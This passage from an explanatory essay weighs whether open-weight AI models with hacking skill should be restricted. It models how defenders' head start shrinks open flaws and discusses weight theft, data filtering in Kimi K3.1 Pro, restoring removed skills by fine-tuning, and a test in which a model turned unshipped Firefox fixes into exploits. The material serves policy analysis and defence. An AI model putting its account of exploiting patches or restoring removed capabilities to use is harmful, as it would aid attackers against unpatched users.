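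The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing he couldn't already get. But AI has made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Larkfield's booking site is a likely target for such attacks because it runs an old release with a published flaw. Restricting the best models would do little to protect it, because a much weaker model can look up a known flaw and try to exploit it.

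### What a head start is worth

Supporters of access tiers can accept that a comparable open model will arrive eventually. They argue that the delay gives defenders time to make repairs, which AISI calls "preparation time".

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a new model to a group of trusted defenders, who use it to find 1,000 flaws in widely used software. The software's makers fix 100 a month. After six months, an open-weight model of similar ability appears, and anyone can use it to find the same flaws. By then the makers have fixed 600, leaving 400 unfixed.

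If there are *N* flaws, *r* are fixed each month and the copy arrives after a lag of *L* months, then *N* − *rL* flaws are still open when it arrives, or zero if that is negative. This number varies widely with the lag and the repair rate.

| Lag before a comparable open model | 50 fixed a month | 100 fixed a month | 200 fixed a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 850 open | 700 open | 400 open |
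| 4 months | 800 open | 600 open | 200 open |
| 6 months | 700 open | 400 open | 0 open |
| 7 months | 650 open | 300 open | 0 open |
| 10 months | 500 open | 0 open | 0 open |

The three-month row is close to Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The four- and seven-month rows match AISI's range, and ten months is the top of AISI's range for 2025. Doubling the repair rate has the same effect as doubling the lag. At 100 repairs a month, if the lag falls from seven months to four, another 300 flaws stay open. Raising the rate to 175 a month would make up for this.

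Counting only the open flaws understates the benefit, because how long each one stays exposed also matters. If everyone got the model on the first day, attackers could use all 1,000 flaws immediately, and the makers would need ten months to fix them. The total exposure would be 5,000 flaw-months (1,000 flaws, each open for five months on average). With a six-month head start, 400 flaws are exposed for an average of two months each, or 800 flaw-months. The gate removes 84% of the exposure even though it leaves 40% of the flaws open. With a three-month head start, it removes 51%.

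These figures overstate the gate's benefit because they assume a steady repair rate. Makers tend to fix the easy flaws first, and some products no longer have a maker. If makers fixed a tenth of the remaining flaws each month instead of a constant 100, 531 would be open after six months and 282 after a year. The figures also assume that trusted defenders find every flaw an attacker would, and that nobody steals the weights in the meantime. If someone stole the weights after one month, defenders would have only a one-month head start over at least that thief.

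Real repair rates can be much higher than in the example, and AI helps to write fixes as well as find flaws. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At that rate, the makers would fix all 1,000 flaws in the example before any copy arrived.

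But a published fix protects only the people who install it, and it also reveals the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which Z.ai's GLM 5.3 studied Firefox fixes that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned these into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with such a model doesn't need to find the flaw himself. For this kind of attack, the defenders' head start begins when users can get the update.

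The repair rate in the calculation should therefore count installed fixes. By that measure Larkfield's rate was zero, because nobody at the clinic had installed the new release of its booking software, even though the makers had fixed the flaw long before Pell's test. A longer lag wouldn't have helped Larkfield, but a cheap service that installed its updates would have.

### Controls on the model itself

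Developers can also try to delay copying, or make the copied model less dangerous. Each approach changes a different part of the head-start calculation.

Weight security keeps theft from shortening the lag. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and describes five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Because the weights are so large, one useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. At one megabyte a second, copying a model of that size would take about 32 days, which would give staff time to notice and stop the transfer. FireEye's tools could have been copied far more quickly under the same limit. The limit doesn't help if an employee carries the weights out on a disk, and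 weight security is irrelevant once the developer publishes the weights.

Developers can filter training data to try to produce a model with less to misuse. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and, unusually, measured the effect. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

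It then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores alongside those of two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
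|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The released model fails 19% of the time, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5%. But extra training had raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3, and filtering lowered it by less than ten. Most of the skill seems to come from coding ability. Moonshot ran its own test, which gives the model a hint, so the scores don't show how well the model would find flaws by itself.

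Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). By its own figures, it met that goal, since the released model scores below a DeepSeek model that people could already download. Because attackers could already get the DeepSeek model, Moonshot's cuts to its own model's hacking ability did little to limit the capability available to them, and mainly avoided adding to it.

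According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, and K3's weights were already public. Someone with enough computing power could also start from K3 and add the security exercises back into the training. Few criminals could afford that, but a government could.

Resistance to fine-tuning is meant to stop anyone with a copy of the model from restoring what the developer removed. The most encouraging result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch without texts about biological threats. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such texts, far more than earlier methods could withstand. However, they could still use the dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

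That exception matters more for hacking. An agent can look up details of known flaws on the public internet while it works. A developer can leave out texts about pathogens and still have a good coding model, but it can't leave out knowledge of how programs fail, because programmers need that knowledge to fix bugs. Moonshot's small reduction is consistent with this. Training a model to forget hacking is therefore likely to work less well than training it to forget how to grow a virus, though nobody has shown how much less.

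Delaying release adds to the lag. Z.ai postponed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws. While the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch how people misuse it and can still decide not to release the weights. In the invented case, each extra month would leave 100 fewer flaws open, but a company acting alone gets this benefit only until another developer releases an equally good model.

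A government could delay several companies at once. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find flaws. The proposal was still open for comment late that month. If rules like these prevented the leading Chinese models from being published, the best open model by Raschka's measure would be Amazon's, and the lag would roughly double from three months to six. At 100 repairs a month, 400 flaws would then remain unrepaired instead of 700. Such rules would not affect copies people already have.

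### The case for open weights

Open weights are useful for the same reasons they are hard to control. If Tarn runs a model on its own computers, Larkfield's passwords and network map never reach a developer, which solves the confidentiality problem that stored conversations create. Nobody can withdraw the model halfway through a job. If Pell worked alone, she could also use it to develop exploits, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would normally let her do with their models.

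Willison thinks the restrictions on hosted models may be making everyone less safe. He cites Hugging Face, which those models refused to help during a break-in, and notes that Chinese open models seemed to have no such limits. An attacker can pick whichever model suits him, including one he has altered, while a defender who follows the rules may be refused help. Access tiers have reduced this imbalance since July, but only for people admitted to them.

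Open models can also help secure software that nobody pays to protect. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect their own code, including old, neglected systems like those in the long tail of the head-start calculation. A small clinic, or a volunteer who maintains a forgotten program, may never join an access programme. AISI describes the risk from open weights as persistent and irreversible, but it also uses them for safety research that requires looking inside a model.

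Many of the benefits of open models have nothing to do with security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Māori broadcaster building speech models for a language with no commercial market, and East African farmers who use phones with no signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves. It also reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban broad enough to stop every dangerous model could easily have blocked these uses too.

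A cassava model doesn't need to write exploits, so a developer that knew how could remove that skill without making the model less useful to farmers. This is harder with a model for security work, because the exploit that helps Pell convince a sceptical client would also help a thief. The argument for publishing a model with that skill is strongest when a similar model is already available, as one was when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. The argument is much weaker for the first open model that can do what only restricted models could do before, because its release ends the head start for everyone still installing fixes.
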